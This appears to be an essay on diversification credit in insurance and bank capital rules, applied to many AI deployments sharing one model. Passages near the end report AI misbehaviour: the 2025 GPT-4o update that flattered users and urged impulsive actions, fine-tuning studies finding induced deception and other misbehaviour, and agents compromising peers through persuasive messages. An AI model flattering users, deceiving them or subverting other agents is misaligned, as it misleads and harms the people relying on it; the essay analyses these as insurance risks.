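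The default charge comes from a model that covers losses in 99.9% of years. The committee concedes that a bank cannot test such a model by comparing its forecasts with actual results, because that would take thousands of years of data. Banks must instead rely on indirect checks, including stress tests that go beyond anything in the historical record. They must also base default correlations on at least ten years of objective data, and they may not make portfolios look less risky by choosing a high correlation for hedged ones and a low correlation for unhedged ones.

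### Risks with too few prices to model

A bank may include a risk in its expected shortfall (ES) model only if it has enough real price observations for that risk. The basic test requires 24 observations in a year without long gaps, or 100 in total. Many risks fail this test, such as the credit spread of a company whose bonds rarely trade.

For each of these risks, the bank devises a stress scenario at least as severe as the ES standard and calculates the loss. If the supervisor does not accept the scenario, the charge is the largest loss possible. The bank then combines the charges with a parameter of 0.6:

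Combined charge = √[ (0.6 × sum of charges)² + (1 − 0.6²) × sum of squared charges ]

Ten charges of 10 add up to 100. The first term is 60², or 3,600, and the second is 0.64 × 1,000, or 640. The square root of their sum, 4,240, is about 65, so the bank gets a credit of about 35%.

The second term becomes less important as the number of risks grows. If the bank holds 100 charges of 1 each, the combined charge is about 60.5. It never falls below 60% of the sum, however many risks the bank adds. This floor limits what a firm can gain by splitting one risk into many, whereas the Solvency II formula sets no such limit. Dividing a charge of 100 into ten equal parts still lowers it to 65, but dividing it further can lower it to 60 at most.

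Multiplying out the formula gives the square-root formula with a parameter of 0.36 (0.6 squared) for every pair of risks. It also has the same structure as the credit formula, because each risk depends on a shared factor with a weight of 0.6 and on its own separate causes with a weight of 0.8. In a large portfolio, the separate causes cancel out but the shared factor remains, so the floor is 60%. The rule applies where data are scarce, so it is a possible template for AI risks.

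The Basel Committee allows a larger credit for idiosyncratic credit-spread and share-price risks, meaning movements specific to one company after removing whatever affects the market as a whole. A bank can use a parameter of zero for these risks if it first carries out an analysis and demonstrates to its supervisor that zero is appropriate. Otherwise the parameter is 0.6. The bank must therefore show that the risks are independent, and a lack of evidence of correlation is not enough. With a parameter of zero, ten charges of 10 combine to about 32 instead of 65. The rules still add together the totals for credit spreads, share prices and everything else.

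### Where the market-risk rules stand in December 2026

Canada and Japan have put the FRTB rules into force, but as of early December 2026 the EU, the UK and the United States had not.

Banks in the EU have had to apply the rest of Basel III since the start of 2025, but the European Commission postponed the market-risk part twice, after which it had no legal power to postpone it again. In June 2026 it adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), which softens the rules from 1 January 2027 until the end of 2029. The new rules still start to apply in 2027, but a bank whose requirement would rise can use a multiplier to bring it back to its level under the old rules. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) described this less precisely as a delay. According to the European Commission's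 *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, the relief would take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council did not object within three months, or six if they extended the period.

Two of the temporary changes affect the diversification credit directly. A bank may now model a risk with only two observed prices in a year if it assumes it would need longer to sell the position. This moves risks out of the 0.6 formula and into the ES model, where the bank can use its own correlations within each class. The Commission also raised a correlation parameter for EU carbon permits, which lowers the requirement, as one would expect if banks mainly hold permits in offsetting positions. The Commission cited data for the carbon change, but its main reason for the package was that European banks might otherwise face stricter rules than their American and British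 competitors.

The Commission expected the UK to apply the standardised approach from 2027 and the internal-model rules from 2028. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies published a new proposal in March 2026. For market risk, it would replace VaR with a measure based on ES (Federal Reserve, *Fact Sheet on Proposals*, 2026). It would also move the largest banks' credit risk to standardised methods (Orrick, *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework*, 2026), so the single-factor formula would no longer set their requirements. The proposal was not yet final on 1 December, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

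Few banks have chosen to use the internal-model rules. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reported that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the FRTB, both opted for the standardised approach. Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, found that the June relief had changed few minds in Europe. The European Commission noted that banks regard the treatment of risks they cannot model as a key obstacle, and that these risks make up more of the total requirement than regulators had expected. The half-weight rule and the 0.6 formula therefore have a short record, and supervisors do not yet know how either would perform in a crisis.

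Banks are asking for more diversification credit under the standardised approach. Wilkes (2026) reported on 3 December, in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, that dealers want a new correlation parameter to recognise diversification across asset classes. The rules now require a simple sum.

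## Where correlation-based credit goes wrong

The formulas for insurers and banks use a single number, a correlation, to describe how two risks are related. A correlation that fits ordinary years well may fit disastrous years badly. For some kinds of loss, no correlation gives a high enough total, and even where a suitable value exists, it may be hard to estimate from a short record. Regulators have remedies for these problems, but most address only one or two of them.

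### Disastrous years that coincide

Two models can give a pair of risks the same correlation but different probabilities that both have a disastrous year. The usual choice is Gaussian dependence, which is how quantities in a joint normal distribution move together. The main alternative, Student t dependence, takes two normal draws for the year and multiplies both by the same random number, which is usually moderate but occasionally very large. A large multiplier makes extreme results more likely for both risks, even if the original draws are unrelated. Lowering a setting called the degrees of freedom makes large multipliers more common.

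Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (2002), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, warned against relying on correlation alone. A better guide to joint disasters is the coefficient of tail dependence. This is the probability that one risk has a year beyond a given percentile when the other does, as that percentile approaches 100. Under Gaussian dependence it is 0 for any correlation below 1. Under t dependence, with ν degrees of freedom and a correlation of ρ, it is:

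Tail dependence = 2 × T[ −√( (ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ) ) ]

T gives the probability that a Student t draw with ν + 1 degrees of freedom falls below a given value. With ν = 4, the coefficient is about 0.08 at a correlation of 0 and about 0.25 at a correlation of 0.5.

Joint disasters can still happen when the coefficient is 0, but they become relatively rarer at more extreme levels. At the one-in-200 level that Solvency II uses, the two models compare as follows.

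| Correlation | Dependence | Chance of a one-in-200 year for the second risk when the first has one | Both in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gaussian | 0.5% | once in 40,000 years |
| 0 | t, four degrees of freedom | about 9% | once in about 2,300 years |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | about 10% | once in about 2,000 years |
| 0.5 | t, four degrees of freedom | about 28% | once in about 720 years |

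Uncorrelated risks with t dependence therefore have joint disasters almost as often as Gaussian risks with a correlation of 0.5.

The effect on capital can be large. Suppose two policies each pay 100 in the worst 2% of years for the risk they cover, and the correlation between the two risks is 0.5. Each policy has a 99.5% VaR of 100. Under Gaussian dependence, both policies pay in about 0.34% of years, which is below the 0.5% threshold, so the combined VaR is only 100. Under t dependence, both pay in about 0.6% of years, so the combined VaR is 200. The square-root formula with a parameter of 0.5 gives 173 in both cases. To match the combined VaR, the parameter would have to be −0.5 in the Gaussian case and 1 in the t case.

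Tail dependence does not always cause this problem. If the losses themselves follow a joint t distribution, the square-root formula gives the correct total with the ordinary correlation, because that distribution is elliptical. The formula fails here because the policies pay a fixed amount, so the losses are far from t-distributed.

The natural remedy is to choose parameters that match the tail. CEIOPS suggested that the coefficient of tail dependence might serve as the parameter where ordinary correlations are inadequate, but this can understate the total. For two risks that each carry a charge of 100 and follow a joint t distribution with a correlation of 0.5, the true total is 173, but using the tail-dependence coefficient of 0.25 as the parameter gives 158. Fitting the parameter to the combined VaR, as CEIOPS advised overall, avoids this error.

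That method still requires an estimate of how often the disasters coincide, and experience provides very little evidence of this. If both risks have a one-in-200 year at the same time once every 720 years on average, a 50-year record has a 93% chance of containing no such year. With Gaussian dependence the chance is about 98%, so a record without one barely helps distinguish the two models.

Supervisors can also keep the Gaussian model and raise its correlation. Raising it from 0.5 to about 0.75 reproduces the t model's frequency of joint one-in-200 years. Basel's high-correlation scenario, which multiplies correlations by 1.25, would raise 0.5 only to 0.625.

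### When pooling raises VaR

VaR can penalise diversification even when losses are small and independent. Suppose two unrelated policies each have a 0.4% chance of paying 100 in a given year. Each has a 99.5% VaR of zero, because its chance of paying is below 0.5%. The chance that at least one pays is about 0.8%, so the combined VaR is 100, even though the separate VaRs add up to zero.

Expected shortfall (ES) fixes this. Each policy pays in four-fifths of its worst 0.5% of cases, so its ES is 80. The two charges add up to 160, but the combined ES is about 100, so the insurer gets a credit of 37%.

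The problem is more serious for losses with very heavy tails. For many catastrophe losses, the probability of exceeding a large amount x falls roughly in proportion to 1/x^α, where α is the tail index. With an index of 2, doubling the amount divides the probability by four. With an index of 1/2, the amount has to quadruple to halve the probability. If the index is 1 or less, the loss has an infinite mean, and the average of a growing sample of losses increases without limit.

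If two independent losses both follow the same one-sided stable distribution with an index of 1/2, their sum has the same distribution as one loss multiplied by four. This follows from the distribution's characteristic function, a formula that identifies a distribution, which Chen and Wang (2024) set out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. The exponent of that formula is proportional to the square root of a variable θ. Adding two independent losses doubles the exponent, and so does multiplying one loss by four, because that multiplies θ by four.

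If one such loss has a VaR of 100, two independent ones have a combined VaR of 400. The combined VaR is twice the plain sum at every probability level. The square-root formula would need a correlation parameter of 7 to produce 400, and even the maximum of 1 gives only 200, so neither better nor stressed correlation estimates can produce the correct total.

The total is so high because one huge loss usually accounts for almost all of it. A second policy doubles the chance of such a loss, and with an index of 1/2 the insurer must hold four times as much to bring that chance back to 0.5%. For any index α below 1, the combined VaR of two one-sided stable losses is 2^(1/α) times the single VaR.

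In *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness*, Ibragimov (2009) found that diversification is still preferable when tails are moderately heavy, but that this preference reverses when they are extremely heavy. Ibragimov and Walden found a similar result for losses with common shocks in *Value at risk under dependence and heavy-tailedness*. Diversification still lowers value at risk (VaR) if the mean is finite and every risk is available to the portfolio, but not if the tails are extremely heavy.

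*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) credited Ibragimov with the result for one-sided stable losses and proved it for Pareto losses with infinite mean. Pareto losses are the standard model of catastrophes. Insurers that pool such losses pay less when their own loss occurs, but they pay more often, and the second effect is larger. *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026) extended the result to independent Pareto losses with different tail indices.

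Their paper also gives a short argument for why the mean must be infinite. ES is an average of VaRs, so if pooling raised VaR at every probability level, it would raise ES too. But pooled ES never exceeds the sum of the separate ES figures. For losses with finite means, both can hold only if pooling makes no difference, which requires the losses to move in lockstep. The argument doesn't rule out losses with infinite means, because their ES is infinite. The two policies that pay 100 are consistent with this result because pooling raises their VaR only at some levels.

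### Could real losses behave this way?

Actual losses are finite because the world contains a finite amount of money, but Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models on the grounds that they often fit the data better. They list studies that estimate tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, the closest of their examples to AI harms. If cyber losses followed the one-sided stable model with these indices, two independent losses would need 2.7 to 3.2 times the capital of one, while a plain sum would provide only twice the capital of one.

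Other evidence is weaker. One study of banks' operational losses found indices between 0.7 and 1.2 across eight business lines. Six were below 1, but only two of those by a statistically significant margin. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, concede that nobody can be sure any real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model.

They also prove that the penalty can remain even when losses are capped, if the cap is high enough. To see how high, suppose each loss follows the stable distribution with an index of 1/2 and has a VaR of 100.

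| Cap on each loss | Combined VaR | Compared with the plain sum of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100% higher |
| 1,000 | 400 | 100% higher |
| 300 | about 300 | 50% higher |
| 150 | about 150 | 25% lower |

The credit returns once the cap falls below about twice the single VaR. An insurer can write a limit that low into its policies, but a company liable to the public for harm from its own AI system usually can't set one, and its losses may stop only when its assets run out.

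ES also restores a credit, as long as there is a cap. With a cap of 1,000, each loss has an ES of about 532 and the two together have an ES of about 867, so the credit is 19%. But ES depends heavily on the cap. Raising the cap to 10,000 increases the single ES to 1,900, while the single VaR stays at 100. Without a cap, ES is infinite and useless for setting capital. Using ES therefore removes VaR's penalty on diversification, but someone still has to estimate the largest possible loss.

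### Structured credit in 2007 and 2008

Investors lost heavily on securities whose safety depended on diversification. Banks had pooled loans and sold claims on the pool, called tranches, which bore losses in a fixed order. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the idea with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. A junior claim takes the first loss, and a senior claim loses money only if both bonds default. The senior claim's high rating is in effect a diversification credit, because its chance of default is 1% if the bonds are independent but 10% if they always default together.

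Banks also pooled tranches from many such deals and divided them again. To test how errors build up, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of default over five years and paid back half its value if it defaulted. The default correlation was 0.2 within a pool and 0 between pools. In each pool, a junior tranche bore losses up to 6% of the total, a middle tranche those from 6% to 12%, and a senior tranche the rest. A second-round deal combined the 40 middle tranches and divided them at the same points.

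The table shows what happened to the ratings when one assumption turned out to be wrong. It leaves out the plus and minus signs that agencies add to their grades. AAA is the top grade, and grades below BBB are speculative.

| Actual value | Senior, first round | Middle, first round | Middle, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Correlation 0.4 | A | BB | B |
| Correlation 0.6 | BBB | B | C |
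| Default probability 7.5% | AAA | B | BBB |
| Default probability 10% | A | CCC | below the scale |

The smallest correlation error in the simulation doubled the parameter, so the paper does not show that small errors in correlation caused the collapse, although people often cite it as proof that they did. The modest error that did so much damage was in the default probability, which rose from 5% to 7.5%. First-round senior tranches kept nearly all of their value even where their ratings fell. Doubling the default probability reduced their expected payoff by only 0.01%, but it halved the expected payoff of the second-round middle tranche.

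Coval and colleagues assumed throughout that different pools fail independently, so the simulation probably understates the danger of second-round deals. Many real mortgage pools held loans from the same regions and years, and a general fall in house prices would affect them all. By 2006, deals backed by other structured securities made up 55% of the market for such pools, up from 2.6% in 1998.

In 2007, Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in pools of asset-backed securities, including 14% of those initially rated AAA. An index of BBB-rated subprime mortgage securities from early 2007 fell from as high as 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. Correlation was only one cause. More borrowers defaulted than expected, forced sales reduced what lenders recovered, and one agency told an investor that its model would break down completely if house prices fell by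 1% to 2% for an extended period. Because the errors all went in the same direction, the episode cannot show how much damage the correlation estimates did on their own.

### Allowing for a wrong estimate

CEIOPS noted that when financial markets fell together in the crisis, a deterioration in one made the others worse. Calm years had shown little of this dependence, so they are a poor guide to correlation in a crisis. CEIOPS had earlier recommended checking whether correlations remain stable under stress. Estimating correlations from crisis data corrects for this bias, but is possible only if the record includes a crisis.

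A short record also leaves a wide margin of error in the estimated correlation. If 12 yearly observations of two risks show a correlation of 0.25, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.38 to 0.72. For 1,000 charges of 1 each, a correlation parameter of 0.25 gives a total of about 501, and 0.72 gives about 849. A firm could report the lower total in good faith even though its data are also consistent with the higher one.

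Coval and colleagues recommend a Bayesian approach, which treats the parameters as uncertain instead of relying on one best estimate. In the earlier example of 1,000 loans, Basel's credit formula gave a stressed loss of 140 at a correlation of 0.19 and 421 at 0.5. If the two correlations are equally likely, using their average of 0.345 gives 264. Allowing for both possibilities gives about 340, because almost all of the worst years occur if the higher correlation is true. Uncertainty about the correlation therefore reduces the diversification credit, as it should. The method still depends on somebody having considered the higher correlation possible.

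A supervisor who trusts no estimate of dependence can use a worst-case bound, the highest total possible for the given stand-alone losses under any form of dependence. This bound equals the plain sum for ES but can be higher for VaR. For example, two normally distributed losses with a VaR of 100 each can have a combined VaR of 218 if the mildest of one risk's worst years coincide with the most extreme of the other's. In the stable example with no cap, the bound is 800.

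Adding up ES charges therefore protects against joint extremes and errors in the correlation, and it prevents pooling from increasing the requirement. It cannot correct stand-alone charges that are too low, as those for subprime mortgages were. It also removes all diversification credit, even for risks that are independent. Basel's half-weight rule for trading risks is a compromise between this worst case and the bank's own estimate.

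## What one shared model does to the total

When many deployments run on one model, that model is an obvious source of dependence between their losses. Nagaraj and Lee account for this by splitting each deployment's loss into a part from causes specific to that deployment and a part from a shock to the shared model, such as a bad update. They can then work out what happens to capital as a company adds deployments, without estimating a correlation for every pair.

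### A floor that more deployments cannot lower

In a given year, the model is:

Loss of one deployment = shared shock + own-cause loss

In any year, the shared shock occurs with probability p and causes an average loss of M per deployment. The own-cause losses have mean μ and are independent of one another and of the shock. They must have finite variance, which rules out the extremely heavy-tailed losses for which pooling can raise the requirement.

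In a very large portfolio, high and low own-cause losses offset each other, so their average per deployment is close to μ every year. Averaging does not reduce the shared shock, because it strikes all the deployments in the same year. The average loss per deployment is therefore about μ in an ordinary year and about M + μ in a year with a shock.

Expected shortfall (ES) at level τ is the average over the worst 1 − τ of years. If p is no greater than 1 − τ, the worst years include every year with a shock, and those years make up a fraction p/(1 − τ) of them. This gives the result:

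Average ES = M × p/(1 − τ) + μ

The formula does not include the number of deployments, so adding more deployments cannot push the average below this floor. If p is greater than 1 − τ, all of the worst years contain a shock and the average ES is M + μ.

Nagaraj and Lee check the formula with a shock of size 1, a 3% chance of a shock, a mean own-cause loss of 0.15 and ES at the 95% level. Years with a shock make up three-fifths of the worst 5%, so the floor on ES is 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.75, compared with an expected loss of 0.18. Their simulation of 2,048 agents gives an ES of 0.752. Without the shared shock, ES would fall towards 0.15.

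A diversification credit is still possible when the floor is above the expected loss. The simulation uses exponentially distributed own-cause losses, which would give one agent held alone an ES of about 0.98, so the large fleet's credit is about 24%. Without the shared shock, the credit would approach 75%.

The size of the floor depends on M and p, and people disagree about both. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or manageable through exclusions in insurance policies, because most deployments are narrow and the market is young, but this will probably change quickly as companies come to depend on a few model providers. Both views fit the formula, since a rare or mild shock produces a low floor.

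Learning more about individual deployments does not lower the floor either. An insurer that inspects each customer carefully can estimate μ more accurately, but M × p/(1 − τ) stays the same. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simulated insurance portfolio, in which better risk information could not make up for leaving tail capital and common shocks out of the premium formula. Because the portfolio was simulated and its risk scores were built to correlate with the true risks, the paper uses the simulation to support only this narrow point.

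### Zero credit in the text, 65% in the simulation

Nagaraj and Lee's simulation shows a substantial diversification credit for a fleet on one model, although they allow such a fleet "zero diversification credit". The simulation covers agents that handle customer operations and measures the capital each agent needs at the 99% level for recoverable financial losses. The parameters are illustrative.

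| Fleet | Capital per agent | Reduction from a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 | – |
| 256 independent agents | $153 | 93% |
| 256 agents on one model | $782 | 65% |

A fleet of agents that share a model costs about five times as much to cover as a fleet of independent agents. But if the agents were comonotone, each would still need $2,245.

The reduction arises because the simulated agents do not all fail together. An agent comes under attack when a mix of a shared factor and a random factor of its own falls below a threshold, just as a borrower defaults in Basel's single-factor formula. The correlation is 0.55, and 3% of the agents' sessions come under attack on average. If only one draw in 100 of the shared factor would be worse, about 41% of the agents come under attack. Attacked agents also lose different amounts, and these differences average out across the fleet,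 as own-cause losses do in the theorem.

The correlation of 0.55 is an assumption, and a higher correlation would shrink the credit. At 0.9, the same bad draw would put about 85% of the agents under attack. Nobody has estimated the correlation for a real fleet, so neither the 65% nor the zero is a forecast.

For a single firm's agents, Nagaraj and Lee treat the correlation of failures on a shared model as close to one and recommend charging the plain sum. That would be $2,245 per agent, almost three times what their simulation requires. Their more precise advice for fleets is to charge the shared shock in full and pool only the own-cause part, which is consistent with both the theorem and the simulation.

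### A thousand deployments and one rare failure

Suppose a company has 1,000 deployments on one model. Each deployment has a 1% chance per year of an independent loss of $1 million. There is also a small chance of a shared failure that costs every deployment $1 million. No deployment can lose more than $1 million in a year, which keeps the sums simple.

Each deployment has at least a 1% chance of losing $1 million. A 99.5% VaR ignores only the worst 0.5% of outcomes, so each stand-alone charge is $1 million and the 1,000 charges total $1,000 million. The stand-alone ES charges have the same total. The combined requirement depends on the chance of the shared failure.

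| Yearly chance of shared failure | Combined VaR | VaR credit | Combined ES | ES credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $19 million | 98% | $20 million | 98% |
| 0.1% | $19 million | 98% | $216 million | 78% |
| 0.4% | $21 million | 98% | $804 million | 20% |
| 0.6% | $1,000 million | 0% | $1,000 million | 0% |

If the shared failure has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, it accounts for most of the 0.5% of years that VaR excludes. The remaining 0.1%, or about one year in 1,000, is made up of years with more than 21 own-cause losses. VaR is therefore $21 million, barely higher than if the shared failure were impossible. A company that held $21 million would face a loss of $1,000 million once in 250 years on average.

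VaR can thus give almost full diversification credit even when a catastrophe lies just beyond its threshold, because it does not measure how severe the rarer losses are, as *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes. ES counts those losses, and in this example four-fifths of the years it averages contain the shared failure.

No one can yet tell an annual failure probability of 0.4% from one of 0.6%, or one failure in 250 years from one in 167. A 20-year record would have a 92% chance of containing no such failure at the lower rate and an 89% chance at the higher, and no foundation model has been in use for anywhere near that long. Yet choosing between these two equally plausible guesses would change the VaR requirement by a factor of about 48.

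ES is also sensitive to the guess, but it changes gradually, rising by about $200 million for each extra 0.1 percentage points up to the threshold. Nagaraj and Lee accept that a fleet may have seen no such event, or only one, in its history. They favour asking experts for the probability and testing a range of values over relying on a single estimate. A company that reports under VaR would have to test values on both sides of the threshold.

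Most of the credit that ES allows comes from the first few deployments. With a 0.4% chance of shared failure, a single deployment needs $1 million, ten need about $842,000 each, and 1,000 need $804,000 each. As the number of deployments grows, the amount per deployment approaches $802,000. The theorem gives $810,000, which is slightly higher because it allows for a deployment having both a shared loss and a loss from its own cause. Growing from 1,000 customers to 100,000 would therefore not make a company's portfolio meaningfully safer per customer.

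A correlation parameter does not capture this portfolio well. The ordinary correlation between any two deployments' losses is about 0.28 if the shared failure has a 0.4% chance, and 0.37 if it has a 0.6% chance. With these correlations, the square-root formula gives $533 million and $611 million. The 0.4% figure is 25 times the combined VaR, while the 0.6% figure is well below it. Basel's formula for risks with too few prices to model, which never falls below 60% of the sum, gives about $600 million in both cases. To match the ES of $804 million, the parameter would have to be about 0.65, which nobody could find without first knowing how likely the shared failure was.

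Pooling can raise VaR, so a company can also gain by breaking itself up. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* mentions this criticism of VaR. Suppose each deployment has only a 0.3% chance of a loss from its own causes, and the shared failure has a 0.1% chance. Each deployment alone has about a 0.4% chance of a loss, so its VaR is zero. A thousand separate companies with one deployment each would hold no capital, although together they would lose about $4 million a year on average. A single company with all 1,000 deployments would need $8 million. Under ES, each separate company would need about $800,000.

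A shared model need not expose every deployment to every fault. In a second theorem, Nagaraj and Lee scale the shared part of the floor by the fraction of the fleet that the shock can reach. Their example for coding agents is a staged rollout, in which an update goes to a few agents first. If the faulty update in the thousand-deployment example reached only 100 deployments before someone caught it, ES at a 0.4% chance of failure would fall from $804 million to about $92 million. The company would earn a 91% credit by changing how it installs updates, but it would need evidence that the first group was large and varied enough to reveal the fault, and that the provider could not change the model for everyone at once. A staged rollout does not protect against a stolen access key or an attack that already works on the old version.

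### Different harms from the same model

A company could also seek a diversification credit across the different kinds of harm that one deployment can cause. The case for this credit weakens if the same event makes several of those harms worse. Nagaraj and Lee calculate expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach, meaning how many records, accounts or dollars it can affect. Their formula follows the one banks use for expected loan losses, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan lost and the amount owed.

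In the simulation, an attack raises the chance of a financially harmful action from 0.4% to 18% at each step of a 12-step session. The chance of at least one such action in the session rises from about 5% to 91%. The attack also cuts the share of harm that the company can reverse from 85% to 25% and multiplies the reach by 2.5.

Estimating the three factors separately and multiplying their averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session. The true figure is $1,775, or 2.1 times as much. To see why, suppose a deployment is under attack in 10% of months, and an attack raises the chance of a loss from 1% to 21% and the size of the loss from $10,000 to $60,000. The average chance is 3% and the average size is $15,000, and multiplying these gives an expected loss of $450 a month. The true expected loss is $1,350 a month, because losses are larger in the months when they are more likely.

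This is an error in the stand-alone charge, before anyone applies a diversification credit. Correlation between two kinds of harm could not cause it, because expected losses add exactly whatever their correlation. But the same attacks also raise the simulated data losses, so financial and data harm tend to be severe in the same sessions. The diversification credit across kinds of harm would then be smallest in the cases that matter most for capital. For financial loss alone, the 99.9% VaR is $373,084 per session, 210 times the expected loss.

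Suppose a deployment can leak data or misdirect payments, and each harm costs $1 million. Each has a 1% chance per year of happening independently, and an attack that causes both has a 0.6% chance per year. The two harms coincide in slightly more than 0.6% of years, so the combined 99.5% VaR is $2 million and the diversification credit is zero. In a loss record from years without an attack, the two harms would look unrelated. If the company used that record to set the correlation parameter to 0, the square-root formula would give $1.41 million.

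These examples assume a common cause. Experiments on real models offer some evidence that different kinds of misbehaviour share causes but do not always appear together. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause this effect. They then tested the models on subjects outside the training data for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination, dangerous content and hallucination (invented facts).

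They scored each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. In Ministral-3-14B, all eight kinds of behaviour got worse, with average scores from 0.18 to 0.73. In Gemma-4-31B, deception scored 0.43 and nothing else scored above 0.07. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because the training method altered less of that model. An insurer would therefore have reason to give these three models different diversification credits for the same list of harms.

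The overall misalignment rate, measured with a standard set of eight questions, accounted for about 60% of the variation in the detailed profiles. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical overall rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. This suggests that misalignment has a large common component and a specific one, similar to the split between shared and own-cause losses. The profiles became more alike at the highest overall rates. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this may be a ceiling effect, since badly misaligned models have less room to differ. The reason hardly matters for capital, because if the most misaligned models misbehave in every way at once, the diversification credit disappears in the worst cases.

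The experiment provides limited evidence about losses. The researchers used data chosen to cause harm, trained each combination only once and relied on other models to judge the answers. They also measured rates of bad behaviour, which are a poor guide to the cost of a claim. Some of the change in Ministral-3-14B may reflect lost ability, since its scores on ordinary tests also fell. The cause matters much less to an insurer than to someone studying misalignment, because the insurer pays for a harmful answer whether it came from misalignment or lost ability.

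*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from inside the models. Disabling a small set of parameters linked to one type of harmful response also reduced other types, so different harms depend partly on the same components. Because the study concerned responses to harmful requests, it bears more directly on misuse than on everyday mistakes, such as a chatbot quoting the wrong refund terms. Together, the two studies give no support to a correlation parameter of 0 across kinds of harm, but they do not justify a parameter of 1 for every model.

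### When agents respond to one another

So far, each deployment has reacted only to the shared shock and to its own circumstances. Agents that read one another's output or call one another as tools can also pass trouble on. Nagaraj and Lee add a term for this, in which each agent's loss rises by a fraction λ of the average loss among its peers. An initial average loss of 1 then adds λ, which adds λ², and so on. The total is 1/(1 − λ), so:

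Average loss = (shared shock + average own-cause loss) / (1 − λ)

If λ is 0.5, every loss doubles on average. In the simulation, the floor rises from about 0.75 to 1.08 when λ is 0.3 and to 1.89 when λ is 0.6.

The multiplier could eliminate the credit. In the thousand-deployment example with a 0.4% chance of shared failure, and without the $1 million cap, the formula gives an average ES of $810,000 per deployment. The stand-alone charge for a deployment with no peers is about $1,008,000. A λ of only about 0.2 raises the average to that level, and a λ of 0.5 raises it to $1.62 million, about 60% more than the stand-alone charge. Normally, neither the Solvency II formula nor ES can give a total above the sum of the stand-alone charges. The total can exceed that sum here only because the stand-alone charges leave out the effect of the peers. A rule for AI would have to include that effect in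 the stand-alone charge or add it afterwards.

The model also assumes that agents respond in proportion to their peers' losses, however large those become. Real agents might ignore small disturbances or stop at a spending limit, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their equation excludes both possibilities.

With a fixed λ and no shared shock, interaction raises the average loss but creates no lasting tail risk, because the own-cause losses cancel out before the multiplier applies. Tail risk does remain if agents defer to one another more when conditions are bad. In one simulation, the agents share no model, but λ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 in the 3% of cases with stress. ES is then 0.29, which is 0.12 above the expected loss of 0.17. Dividing the fleet into 64 groups that do not interact cuts this gap to about 0.01, but only if stress hits each group independently, which would not be the case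 in a market-wide panic.

There is little evidence on how large λ is. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), who gave language models a herding test first run on financial professionals. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, which suggests a low λ. When instructed to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd when that was profitable. So λ depends partly on how the operator instructs the agents, and two fleets on the same model could warrant different charges. No experiment has tested whether λ rises under stress.

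A loss that starts in one deployment can also spread through the fleet. In the contagion model that Nagaraj and Lee use, an outbreak dies out if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. Suppose each compromises 0.8 others through shared tools and passwords, and another 0.4 through messages that persuade other agents to act. Neither route could sustain an outbreak alone, but together they make 1.2, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 31% of the fleet. Adding the two numbers is valid only if an agent compromised by persuasion can compromise others by both routes. If it can pass on only the message, these numbers are too low for a large outbreak. An insurer deciding whether to pool a loss as own-cause would therefore need to know which other agents the deployment can reach, as well as what caused the loss.

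## Recorded failures that struck many users or several companies' models at once

To set capital for a shared failure, an insurer needs to know how often one happens and what it costs. Since April 2025, a handful of AI events have come close to common-mode failure. Records of these events seldom include a loss figure or a count of the systems that could have failed but did not.

### A bad update to ChatGPT

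On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The Decoder (2025) reported that by the next day free users had the old version back and paying users were due to get it within hours. The fault therefore lasted about four days.

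ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when GPT‑4o became sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Fewer were exposed, since some will have used another model or not used ChatGPT on the affected days. The Decoder reported that the sycophancy arose because OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' immediate thumbs-up ratings.

Nobody knows how much harm the update did. Many users were exposed, but the harm must have varied greatly, because someone in a mental-health crisis had much more to lose than someone asking for a recipe. Basel's credit-risk formula similarly combines one factor shared by all borrowers with each borrower's own luck. An event like this would shrink a diversification credit without removing it. Central hosting also kept the episode short, since OpenAI could restore the old version for everyone within days.

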